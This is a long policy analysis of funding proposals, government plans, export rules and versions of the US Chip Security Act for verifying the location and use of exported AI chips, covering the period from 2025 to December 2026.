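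A later memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), falls between the two in scope. Kraprayoon proposed an NSF fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including a budget for fast research grants. It would cover three fields: the behavior of AI systems, the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, and AI agents. Kraprayoon did not say how to divide the money, but an even split would give hardware about $13 million a year. The hardware portion dealt mainly with stopping theft and sabotage of AI systems. As a cheaper start that needs no new law, Kraprayoon suggested that NSF could run a pilot for $5–10 million and that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and reliability.

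The other think-tank plans did not specify an amount. CNAS's January 2024 report relied on export promises to get chipmakers to pay. That December, CNAS (2024) recommended direct funding but named no sum. IFP's advice on the AI Action Plan (2025) proposed that DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons run a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures, perhaps with money from industry. It did not suggest a prize amount, though which laboratories enter depends on it.

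Legislators have not filled the gap. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in the House in June 2026, would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. It would have the Secretary of Commerce "identify and support research activities" where needed to speed up better security mechanisms, but it authorizes no money for them. The activities it lists are mostly desk work, such as updating descriptions of likely attacks, agreeing on definitions and building databases of existing practices. One of the studies it orders would still be useful to a research program, because Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale.

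| Proposal | Sum for research | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breckenfeld, 2020 | $5 billion, for all hardware security | Not given | Defense, NSF, Energy and NIST |
| CNAS, January 2024 | None named | 18 months to 4 years of work | Mostly chipmakers |
| CNAS, December 2024 | None named | Not given | DARPA, NIST and other research bodies |
| IFP, March 2025 | None named for the prize | Not given | DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons, with industry |
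| Kraprayoon, June 2025 | About $40 million a year, for AI security and reliability | Yearly | NSF |
| IFP, hardware-based verification | About $30 million | 3 years | Public, private or both |
| Huizenga, June 2026 | None authorized | Not given | Commerce, from existing funds |

### Defense research on nearby problems

DARPA's OPTIMA program is a rough guide to the cost of designing a new kind of AI chip. The agency set aside $78 million for the program and awarded $18.6 million of it to a team from Princeton University and EnCharge AI, a startup, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon is funding new chip designs for the AI era*. Ordinary chips spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor, while the Princeton design does the arithmetic inside the memory, which made it 16 times as energy-efficient. OPTIMA is unrelated to verification, but like the proposed programs,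 it involves inventing unusual hardware over several years.

GUARD is closer in subject and much smaller. It is part of the Microelectronics Commons, and the Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* lists it at $4.8 million. Northrop Grumman, the defense contractor, leads a team that is pairing commercial Nvidia GPUs with a "root of security," a component that the rest of the system can trust. The component protects stored data and checks that conditions are safe before it lets the GPU process anything sensitive. The University of Maryland looks for weaknesses in the design. The product is a small module for troops in the field, and the team hopes to raise the paired system from readiness level 2 or 3 to level 5. The department's description gives no dates or results, so GUARD's current status is unclear.

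A component that decides whether a GPU may run is similar to the security module that CNAS proposed for exported chips. However, GUARD does not check a chip's location or report to a regulator. Its owner, the Army, also wants it to work, while a smuggler would want to break the CNAS module and may have hundreds of chips to practice on.

Three other projects on the same list overlap with the parts in IFP's design:

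- Idaho Scientific has $7.8 million over three years for a security-hardened processor that manufacturers can combine with other chips in one package.
- The Army Research Laboratory has $600,000 to improve a printable ink that physically destroys electronics as a defense against tampering.
- The Army has $990,000 to survey the security features and known vulnerabilities of advanced chips, along with tools for testing them.

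Together with GUARD, these come to about $14.2 million, nearly half of what IFP asked for. The Defense Department is developing them separately, mainly for military equipment, and someone would still have to adapt them to data-center GPUs and make them work together.

The Commons spends more on making AI chips efficient. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AI HW) Projects* describes nine projects that cost between $1.6 million and $8.7 million each and $44.6 million in total. Most aim to save power or raise performance, for uses such as drones and satellites, and none is meant to verify where a chip is or what it is doing.

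### An illustration: four teams at OPTIMA's award size

If DARPA paid four teams to build competing versions of a tamper-proof AI chip module, and gave each $18.6 million, the size of the Princeton team's award, the total would be $74.4 million. That is almost all of OPTIMA's budget and about two and a half times IFP's figure.

IFP's $30 million would pay for only 1.6 such teams. Split among four teams, it would give each $7.5 million, slightly less than Idaho Scientific receives for a single processor. So $30 million looks reasonable for one team building a complete prototype, or for several teams each building one part, but it seems small for a contest between complete designs, which is the main attraction of DARPA's method.

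The $74.4 million also leaves out independent testing, which is needed because a team cannot be the only judge of its own prototype's security. If DARPA hired two outside laboratories to attack the prototypes, and each cost as much as the whole GUARD project, the total would rise by $9.6 million to $84 million. The $9.6 million is a guess based on the likely scale of the work. Laboratories that specialize in physical attacks need expensive equipment, and they destroy samples that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

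Production would be a separate expense. Nvidia or another chipmaker would have to fit the winning design into a commercial product, check that it did not slow the chip down, and manufacture it. Public spending on chip facilities is far larger. Tom's Hardware's *DARPA invests $1.4 billion to build multi-chiplet 3D processors* describes a five-year project to modernize two University of Texas plants that will make advanced prototypes, with $840 million from DARPA and $552 million from the state. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes a program to create production capacity for military chips. Adding a security module to an existing product should cost far less than either, because the factories already exist. But the $30 million and $84 million figures are not estimates of what it would cost to get governable chips into data centers.

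### What DARPA and NIST have asked researchers for

No public DARPA or NIST solicitation from 2025 or 2026 appears to name the location or use of AI chips as a research goal. A classified program could exist. DARPA's offices also accept unsolicited ideas under broad calls, so a team could have won money for such work without a dedicated program.

Judging by name, the closest recent effort is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026 with a request for information. They are working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems. According to NSF, the aim is to make AI more reliable, easier for its operators to understand, and secure in "contested environments." These goals concern AI systems, not the location of exported chips, though a researcher might argue that trustworthy hardware serves the security goal. AISS, an older DARPA program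 on secure chip design, is more directly about hardware. DARPA wants its design tools to generate chips with a separate security section, because adding protection to a finished design is nearly impossible. It also wants better ways to confirm, before manufacture, the origin and integrity of ready-made circuit designs used in a chip, but the export problem begins after the chip is sold.

The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, has research money for semiconductors. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ* describes a $500 million CHIPS Act award for using AI to discover new chip materials and reduce dependence on foreign supplies. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reports that Commerce completed an award of up to $38 million to the quantum computing company Diraq in November 2026.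 The SandboxAQ award is more than 16 times IFP's whole budget, and the Diraq award could also exceed it.

Private donors have explicitly sought work on chip verification, which the public solicitations do not name as a goal. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invites designs and prototypes for location verification and for secure limits on the speed of connections between chips. Longview, which advises large donors, expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. The upper figure is a third of what IFP thought a prototype needed.

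New DARPA funding for fiscal year 2027 was also unsettled late in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dated November 15, was still a draft for committee members to debate and amend, though the fiscal year had begun on October 1.

### Enforcement money is a different budget

News about funding for chip controls usually concerns the budget of BIS, the export regulator, which is easy to confuse with funding for verification research. IFP's $30 million figure was for research on verification hardware. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, IFP also urged Congress to meet BIS's request for an additional $32 million in fiscal year 2025, which was for writing and enforcing export controls. The $450 million request for BIS in fiscal year 2027 is also for the regulator's budget.

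The case for a larger BIS budget is strong in its own right. IFP noted that one shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost double what the bureau spent on export enforcement. It suggested charging fees for some export licenses and using part of the fines from violators to reward whistleblowers, so that Congress would not have to provide all the money. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington national security think tank, cited reports that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. It argued that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on that scale and presented location verification as a remedy.

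Location checks could save inspectors' time, and BIS could use a bigger budget to run landmark servers, investigate chips that fail to respond, or buy a finished verification tool. But developing a tamper-proof enclosure, which does not yet exist, requires engineers and several years of failed prototypes. A larger BIS budget would not fund that work unless Congress or the bureau set money aside for it.

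## How the July 2025 AI Action Plan treated the idea

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies on subjects from power lines to DNA synthesis. It can guide agencies but cannot fund them. Only one sentence deals with checking chips remotely, and that sentence doesn't name a research agency.

### The sentence on location verification

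The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) discusses location verification in a passage on export control enforcement, after a call for "creative approaches." The Department of Commerce, the White House science office (OSTP) and the National Security Council (NSC) are to work with industry and "explore" how "new and existing" features for verifying a chip's location could help keep advanced AI chips out of "countries of concern." The full text is available in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies.

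Commerce, OSTP and the NSC share the lead on location verification. OSTP and the NSC are small White House offices that coordinate the work of others. Commerce contains both BIS, a regulator, and NIST, a laboratory, but the plan does not specify which should do the work. It is more specific elsewhere, assigning some tasks to NIST and others to Commerce's telecommunications agency.

"Explore" commits these bodies to very little. The White House used the same verb for other ideas it had not settled on, such as a nationwide water permit for data centers and a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. It used firmer verbs for measures it had decided on. Commerce is to "develop" export controls on the parts of chipmaking machines. The instruction on traditional investigation is also firmer than the one on remote checks. Under the item right after location verification, Commerce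 is to "establish" a new effort with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers divert chips, and to step up monitoring in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer.

The three bodies also have no deadline and need not report. Officials could do everything the sentence requires by meeting Nvidia and concluding that the idea was premature. The White House could have ordered a public consultation on location verification, as it did elsewhere in the plan when it told OSTP to ask the public which federal regulations hold back AI.

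The word "new" is the closest the sentence comes to calling for research. Existing features include the keys that Nvidia builds into the H100, but new ones would have to be developed. The sentence leaves out who would develop and pay for them, though "in collaboration with industry" suggests it might be the chipmakers.

The goal is also narrow, since it is only to establish that a chip is not in certain countries. The plan does not mention licenses that expire, limits on how many chips can be connected, or reports of what a chip is computing.

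The plan does not mention imposing anything, but some readers took the sentence to be stronger than it is. CM Trade Law, a blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, wrote that Commerce had to identify location verification features "to impose on advanced chips," which would be the first step toward a product mandate.

### What the same plan asked of DARPA

The AI Action Plan is much more definite in its passage on the reliability of AI systems. It notes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to trust in defense. Its first recommended action is to "launch a technology development program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency." DARPA is to work with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The program would cover interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs),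 AI control systems, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail).

| | Location verification | Interpretability, control and robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Commerce, OSTP and the NSC | DARPA |
| Partners | Industry | CAISI and NSF |
| Action | Explore the use of features | Launch a technology development program |
| Goal | Ensure that chips are outside certain countries | Advance three fields of research |
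| Related actions | More monitoring of exported chips | Priority in the national AI research plan, and a hackathon |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Budget | None | None |

As the last two rows show, the White House attached no money or timetable to either request. It asked DARPA for a research program, while on chip verification it asked for an exploration. The DARPA request seems to have led to AI Forge, which was announced in June 2026, involves the same three organizations and has similar aims.

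The Action Plan calls for research programs on other subjects but not on chip verification. Its drafters may have thought the technology was nearly ready, as the word "existing" suggests, or they may have seen verification only as a matter for export officials.

Other parts of the plan covered related subjects but not chip verification. The White House endorsed long-term support for focused research organizations, which IFP had suggested as one way to build a chip verification prototype, but it wanted them to use AI to make scientific discoveries. It told Commerce to review semiconductor research programs, but only to speed the use of AI tools in chip manufacturing. It also wanted an export program for complete packages of American hardware, models and software that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards." A location check could be one of those requirements, though the plan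 does not mention one.

The plan's recommendation closest to this idea calls for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the NSC and NIST to lead the development of technical standards for high-security data centers. These data centers would run AI on the government's most sensitive data and must resist attacks by the most capable foreign states. A standard for them would partly overlap with one for protecting the key in an exported chip, though the data center's owner, as with GUARD, wants the protection to work.

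OSTP published more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The plan mentions location verification, which IAPS and others favored, but not IFP's proposed prize for tamper-resistant enclosures.

### Officials' statements and hidden trackers

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP and one of the plan's architects, gave the fullest official comment in a Bloomberg Television interview on August 5, 2025. He said there was discussion of "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" to track their location better (The Star, *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says*, 2025). Physical changes would go well beyond a firmware update, so Kratsios had more options in mind than the plan spells out. He also said he had not personally spoken with Nvidia or AMD about the idea. His staff or the Commerce Department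 may have done so.

Since then, neither BIS nor the White House appears to have published a rule, guidance or request for information devoted to location verification, though officials may have continued the discussion in private. In October 2023, by contrast, BIS asked the public for technical ideas and described the kind of chip it had in mind.

The government did track some chips in a simpler way. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. The trackers went only into selected shipments already under investigation. Law enforcement has used such devices for decades, though their use on chips is fairly new (Fortune, 2025).

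A tracker in the packaging can follow chips before they are installed, which pings cannot do. It becomes useless once somebody finds it or unpacks the chips. It can help prosecutors build a case against one smuggler, but it cannot monitor a hundred thousand installed chips, and it requires no research on chip design.

### China questions Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, eight days after the plan came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

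In its statement, the regulator blamed American lawmakers who wanted tracking features on exported chips, and did not mention the Action Plan. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translated the statement, linked the summons to both the plan and the lawmakers' bill. The timing is consistent with a link to the plan, but China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on July 21, two days before the White House published the plan, that foreign chips might contain backdoors through which a manufacturer could turn on cameras or collect data.

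Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them." The Chinese regulator had combined two claims, that the chips could be located and that they could be shut off remotely, and Nvidia answered mainly the charge about control. The two capabilities are separate. A signed reply to a ping helps to show where a chip is without giving anyone control over it, and an off-switch does not necessarily reveal a location. Both Nvidia's denial and the claim that it could locate its chips might therefore be true.

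In August 2025, Nvidia made a longer argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It argued that any such built-in control is a single weak point that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as proof. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a location check that cannot turn anything off.

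Nvidia did accept software that monitors and diagnoses its machines "with the user's knowledge and consent." A customer could use such software to prove voluntarily where its chips are. That would help honest cloud companies, but a smuggler would decline to take part.

The summons carried little direct legal risk. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review like the one that Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed in 2023. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products. Nvidia was not under such a review when it was summoned.

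On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging purchases of the H20, particularly for government work. Fear of tracking was probably only one motive. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese skepticism had jumped after members of Trump's cabinet publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

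### How chip sales to China changed the incentives

The administration had blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July, about a week before it published the plan. Officials presented the reversal as part of a trade deal to secure Chinese rare-earth magnets. The White House was calling for better ways to keep advanced chips out of China while allowing Nvidia to sell a less advanced one there.

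In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, along with equivalent and weaker chips. BIS would now judge license applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. Under its conditions, exports must not divert factory capacity from American customers, the recipient must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance (BIS, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls the conditions strict, but none of these three shows where a chip goes after delivery. While testing a chip, the laboratory could also record its public key for later checks, but the required test covers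 only performance.

Location verification is still useful when some chip sales to China are legal. The most advanced chips still cannot go to China without special permission, and a chip registered in Malaysia should still be in Malaysia. But once some H200s are in China lawfully, finding one there does not by itself prove a violation. An inspector also needs a list of licensed chips and their approved owners, and must check who holds a chip as well as which country it is in.

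The sales also weaken the market incentive that CNAS had counted on, because the government let the H20 back into China in return for magnets, not security features. Such features might even lose Nvidia customers in China.

Nvidia could avoid part of that problem with a chip made only for China, such as the H20. Nobody needs to verify that such a chip has stayed out of China, so Nvidia could omit location features, although Chinese buyers might not believe it had. This is harder with the H200 because Nvidia sells it worldwide. Unless Nvidia made a separate version for China, a feature meant for chips in Singapore would also be in chips bound for Shanghai.

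All this gave the administration reasons to go slowly on location verification, but any claim that it did so for those reasons is a guess based on incentives and timing.

### The rules of 2026

BIS returned to tightening controls later in the year, but with legal tools. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips even when the chips go to subsidiaries abroad. Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz that BIS called this a clarification of a rule in place since 2023. A location check cannot enforce that rule, because a Chinese subsidiary's servers in Malaysia will correctly report their location as Malaysia.

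A much larger rule followed in November, after reports that some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) presented it as a response to the affair. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and makes two main changes for exported chips:

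- Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that an overseas data center will use them to rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion.

The rule's summary relies on licenses, reporting and companies' checks on their customers. It does not mention location verification.

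The remote-access control creates a separate verification problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when the chips' combined "total processing performance," a score defined by BIS, exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, in one data center or several linked ones.

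In the new control, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online stores and social networks use to suggest products and posts. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. The data center needs a license if the retailer uses them to train a language model, but not if it uses them only to recommend products. A location check would give the same result in both cases. Distinguishing them requires reliable reports of what the chips are doing, which the Action Plan left out.

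The requirement for the five countries, by contrast, gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) an obvious way to promote location checks. It could have offered an exemption or faster approval for chips whose location can be verified, much as CNAS proposed in December 2024. Instead, BIS exempted shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, provided that exporters file reports. It similarly announced that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive AI chips in the United Arab Emirates without licenses, citing the country's promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. CNAS had named the Emirates as a place where approval should depend on location verification. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so companies and researchers can still propose a different exemption for the five countries.

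Responsibility for chip policy had also shifted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the NSC had written and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The Action Plan had made the NSC one of three bodies in charge of exploring location verification, so the NSC now had a major rule in which to use the results. BIS may have lacked the staff to lead. In July 2026 a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had raised concerns about the agency's staffing, enforcement and a slowdown in its rulemaking.

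Nvidia took the most concrete step toward routine location checks. On November 30, it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its fleet software, which shows where each GPU is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the records are used in BIS audits. BIS therefore receives location data without having written a rule on it or paid for research. Nvidia controls the software that produces this data, which is supposed to police Nvidia's own sales. Senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about those sales on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

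## The Chip Security Act and the defense bills, May 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia's tracking requirement for cloud providers is a company policy, which Nvidia can change or drop. Since May 2025, members of both parties in Congress have been trying to put firmer requirements into law through the Chip Security Act. The bill's product mandate would require exported AI chips to have safeguards against diversion. Its study mandate would direct the Department of Commerce to assess stronger safeguards, which the department could then require. As of December 5, 2026, neither mandate was law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense bill.

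### The requirement for exported chips

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate on May 8, 2025. Its first part gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement covered chips and computers in categories that BIS already controls.

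Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, and later versions kept this limit. It could require a chip that already holds a key to send a signed reply to a ping, but it could not require a tamper-proof casing that nobody has built. The limit protects manufacturers from requirements they cannot meet. It also means the mandate gives them little reason to do research, unlike the export promises that CNAS proposed in January 2024, which would have rewarded features that did not yet exist.

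Companies with export licenses would also have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A company that never checked on its chips would have little to report. The bill allowed Commerce to check the location and ownership of chips itself and to keep a register of every exported chip and its current user, but did not require it to do either.

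Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill in the House a week later. The official record of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven cosponsors, which makes four Republicans and four Democrats including Huizenga. The cosponsors include Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist.

### The study of stronger mechanisms

The second part of both bills would give Commerce a year to assess what else to add to exported chips. It would have to examine ways to stop owners from tampering with a chip, ways to verify workloads, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. For each method, Commerce would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of creating new vulnerabilities, and how easily someone could defeat the method. Within two years of finishing the assessment, it would have to require whichever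 mechanisms it had found appropriate. It would then review newly developed mechanisms every year.

Cotton's Senate bill would have had Commerce do the assessment "in coordination with the Secretary of Defense," while the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* left it to Commerce alone. The Senate wording would have involved the Defense Department, which contains DARPA, but it did not mention DARPA or call for the department to build anything.

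Changing how a stolen chip functions could mean slowing it down or switching it off. Foster wanted to do more than study this. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he was planning a bill under which regulators would require advanced GPUs to have a valid operating license in order to start. This resembles the offline licensing that RAND and CNAS had described. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored later that month, required the tracking but left the question of disabling chips to the assessment.

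The hardest item in the assessment is an estimate of what it would cost to defeat each mechanism "at-scale." Scale matters because much of the cost of an attack comes before the first success:

cost per chip = F / N + c

Here F is the cost of working out how to extract the key from one model of chip, c is the cost of repeating the attack on each chip, and N is the number of chips. As an invented example, suppose F is $5 million and c is $2,000. A smuggler with 100 chips would pay $52,000 for each one, which is probably more than the chip is worth, so the mechanism would stop them. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay $2,500 each and still make a large profit. If the weakness is in software, c may be close to zero, and the mechanism fails against anyone who obtains the attack.

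The reliable way for Commerce to learn F and c is to pay skilled people to attack real chips, although it could instead ask experts to guess them. Most of the think-tank proposals recommended paying for such attacks, but neither bill provided for them.

### The drafts of July and August 2025

A draft substitute for the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, would extend Commerce's deadline for the first requirement from 180 days to one year. The draft marks its changes against the May text, but the public copy runs the old and new words together, as in "180 daysone year," so a quick reader could mistake the old deadline for the current one. The provision on the assessment has the same problem, with "two" and "one" side by side.

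The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which Huizenga's drafters finished on August 29, settles both points. It would give Commerce one year for the first requirement and two years for the assessment. However, the report on the assessment's results would still be due after one year, a year before Commerce had to finish the assessment. This was probably an oversight, since the August text was visibly unfinished. One drafter had left a question in brackets about the register of exported chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

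The drafters also loosened the requirement itself. In May, a chip security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, with no examples. The July and August drafts listed four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still has secure control of all its chips;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
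- anything else that Commerce finds can verify location "with significant confidence."

The second option suits companies that own and run data centers abroad, such as the large American cloud providers. Under it, the chips in those data centers might never have to respond to a ping.

The drafters also narrowed the research that Commerce had to do. They removed workload verification and changes to a chip's functioning from the list of required subjects, leaving tamper prevention as the only method named. A catch-all clause still let Commerce study any other way to prevent unauthorized use, but Congress would no longer require work on determining what a chip is computing, information that BIS turned out to need for its November 2026 rule on remote access.

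Under a new clause, nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or a hardware-based location mechanism. The clause does not forbid Commerce to require such features, and Commerce already has broad powers over exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Still, an official who wanted to fund work on a new hardware mechanism could hardly cite this bill as encouragement.

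In return, the drafters strengthened the commercial incentive. Commerce would develop rewards for companies that adopted better mechanisms, including faster processing of their export license applications. This is a modest version of the conditional licensing that CNAS proposed the previous December. Faster processing is worth less than a presumption of approval, because Commerce could still deny the license.

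The August amendment was meant for the fiscal year 2026 defense bill, which became law in December 2025 without the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's bill still needed a committee vote.

### Smuggling cases and the committee vote

The bill got another chance in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the case involving the servers and the hair dryer. One of the three defendants was a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker. The case gave the bill "new urgency," according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In a letter that month, Sen. Cotton's office cited the arrests to argue for location verification but conceded that "no tool is foolproof."

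A second case followed on March 25, the day before the committee met. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes it as an alleged plot by two Americans and a Chinese national to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 a chip, which is closer to the price of a server with eight GPUs. The 600 "chips" may therefore be servers, which would mean the case involved several thousand GPUs.

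The cases were good evidence that existing checks fail, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. A ping could have shown that a server was not answering from its approved site. An inspector could also have found this out by switching the servers on.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26. A press release from Rep. Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*, gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote that afternoon. Committees often approve a bill by voice vote and record members' votes later in the day, which may explain the difference.

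Supporters described the bill as more technical than it was. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to vote for the bill and described it as requiring chip manufacturers to adopt technical security measures. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, said the bill would advance the AI Action Plan "by implementing location verification." The committee's text allowed location verification but did not require it. The bill also predated the Action Plan by two months, so it cannot have originated there, although Huizenga said the text had benefited from the administration's technical assistance.

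### What the committee approved

Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, compared the committee's text with the May 2025 bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). As Rehman quotes it, the committee's text would give Commerce a year to require, "to the maximum extent practicable," a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to one of the "destinations of concern."

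Unlike the test in the 2025 bills, this one required Commerce to establish only whether a chip had gone somewhere forbidden, not where it was. Timed pings suit this test because they can rule out a country without fixing an exact location. But smugglers often move chips in stages, and a chip that went without permission from Malaysia to Thailand would pass the test until it left for China.

The committee also made the bill's reporting requirement stricter. Under the 2025 bills, companies could wait for credible information before reporting to BIS, so a smuggled chip that stopped responding might never have been reported. The committee's text would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs.

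False alarms could be a serious problem. IAPS had guessed that chips in their proper places might fail its strictest timing test more than half the time. At that rate, if companies ran the test once on 100,000 chips and reported every failure, BIS would receive over 50,000 reports, nearly all of them about honest customers. Repeated pings, closer landmarks or a looser test would reduce the number of false alarms, and an inspection could settle many of the remaining cases. Commerce would have to choose among these options in its rule.

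The table compares the main versions, along with the amendment that Huizenga filed for the defense bill three months later.

| Version | First requirement due | Inspections listed as an option | Assessment of stronger mechanisms due | Defense Department's role | After the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | No | 1 year | Works with Commerce on the assessment | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate |
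| House bill, May 2025 | 180 days | No | 1 year | None | Same |
| House draft, July 2025 | 1 year | Yes | 2 years | None named | Same |
| House committee, March 2026 | 1 year | Yes | 2 years | Advises on the first requirement | Commerce may require them |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | 1 year | Yes | 2 years, after a first report at 210 days | Advises on the requirement and the later assessments | Commerce may require them |

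The change in the last column matters most for new technology. Under the 2025 versions, a mechanism that Commerce judged appropriate would have become compulsory within two years. Under the versions from March 2026 onward, Commerce could judge a mechanism appropriate and still not require it. Chipmakers would therefore face less pressure to develop better mechanisms.

Rehman complained mainly about delay. The assessment could take two years and a requirement two more, so improved mechanisms could be four years away. Rehman assumed that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, had pushed for the extra time. Huizenga credited "industry feedback" in general, which is consistent with that assumption but does not show who asked for which change. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

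### Inspections in place of electronic checks

Rehman also objected that the inspections need only be "periodic." An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make both scheduled and unannounced visits. The Super Micro prosecution supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly set up their replicas for auditors and for a Commerce inspection.

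How well an inspection works depends heavily on what the inspector does. Suppose 30% of the servers in a warehouse are replicas. An inspector who reads stickers may find nothing wrong. An inspector who picks 20 servers at random, powers them up and tests their cryptographic identity will miss the fraud only if all 20 are real, which has a probability of about 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The inspector does not need to test every machine or know in advance which ones look suspicious.

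The calculation assumes that the chips' keys are secure and that the owner can't bring in real servers for the day, so inspections would still need to be unannounced. But it shows that the inspection option is not necessarily a loophole, because a rule that specified random samples and cryptographic tests could catch more cheating than a badly designed ping. The committee's text could also allow a rule that specified neither.

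The option reduces the demand for new technology. If a company can comply by sending auditors once or twice a year, it will compare their cost with that of engineering and often choose the auditors. This is reasonable for the company and for anyone who wants a working rule within a year. But it does little to advance the governable chips that CNAS wanted, which were supposed to make most visits unnecessary.

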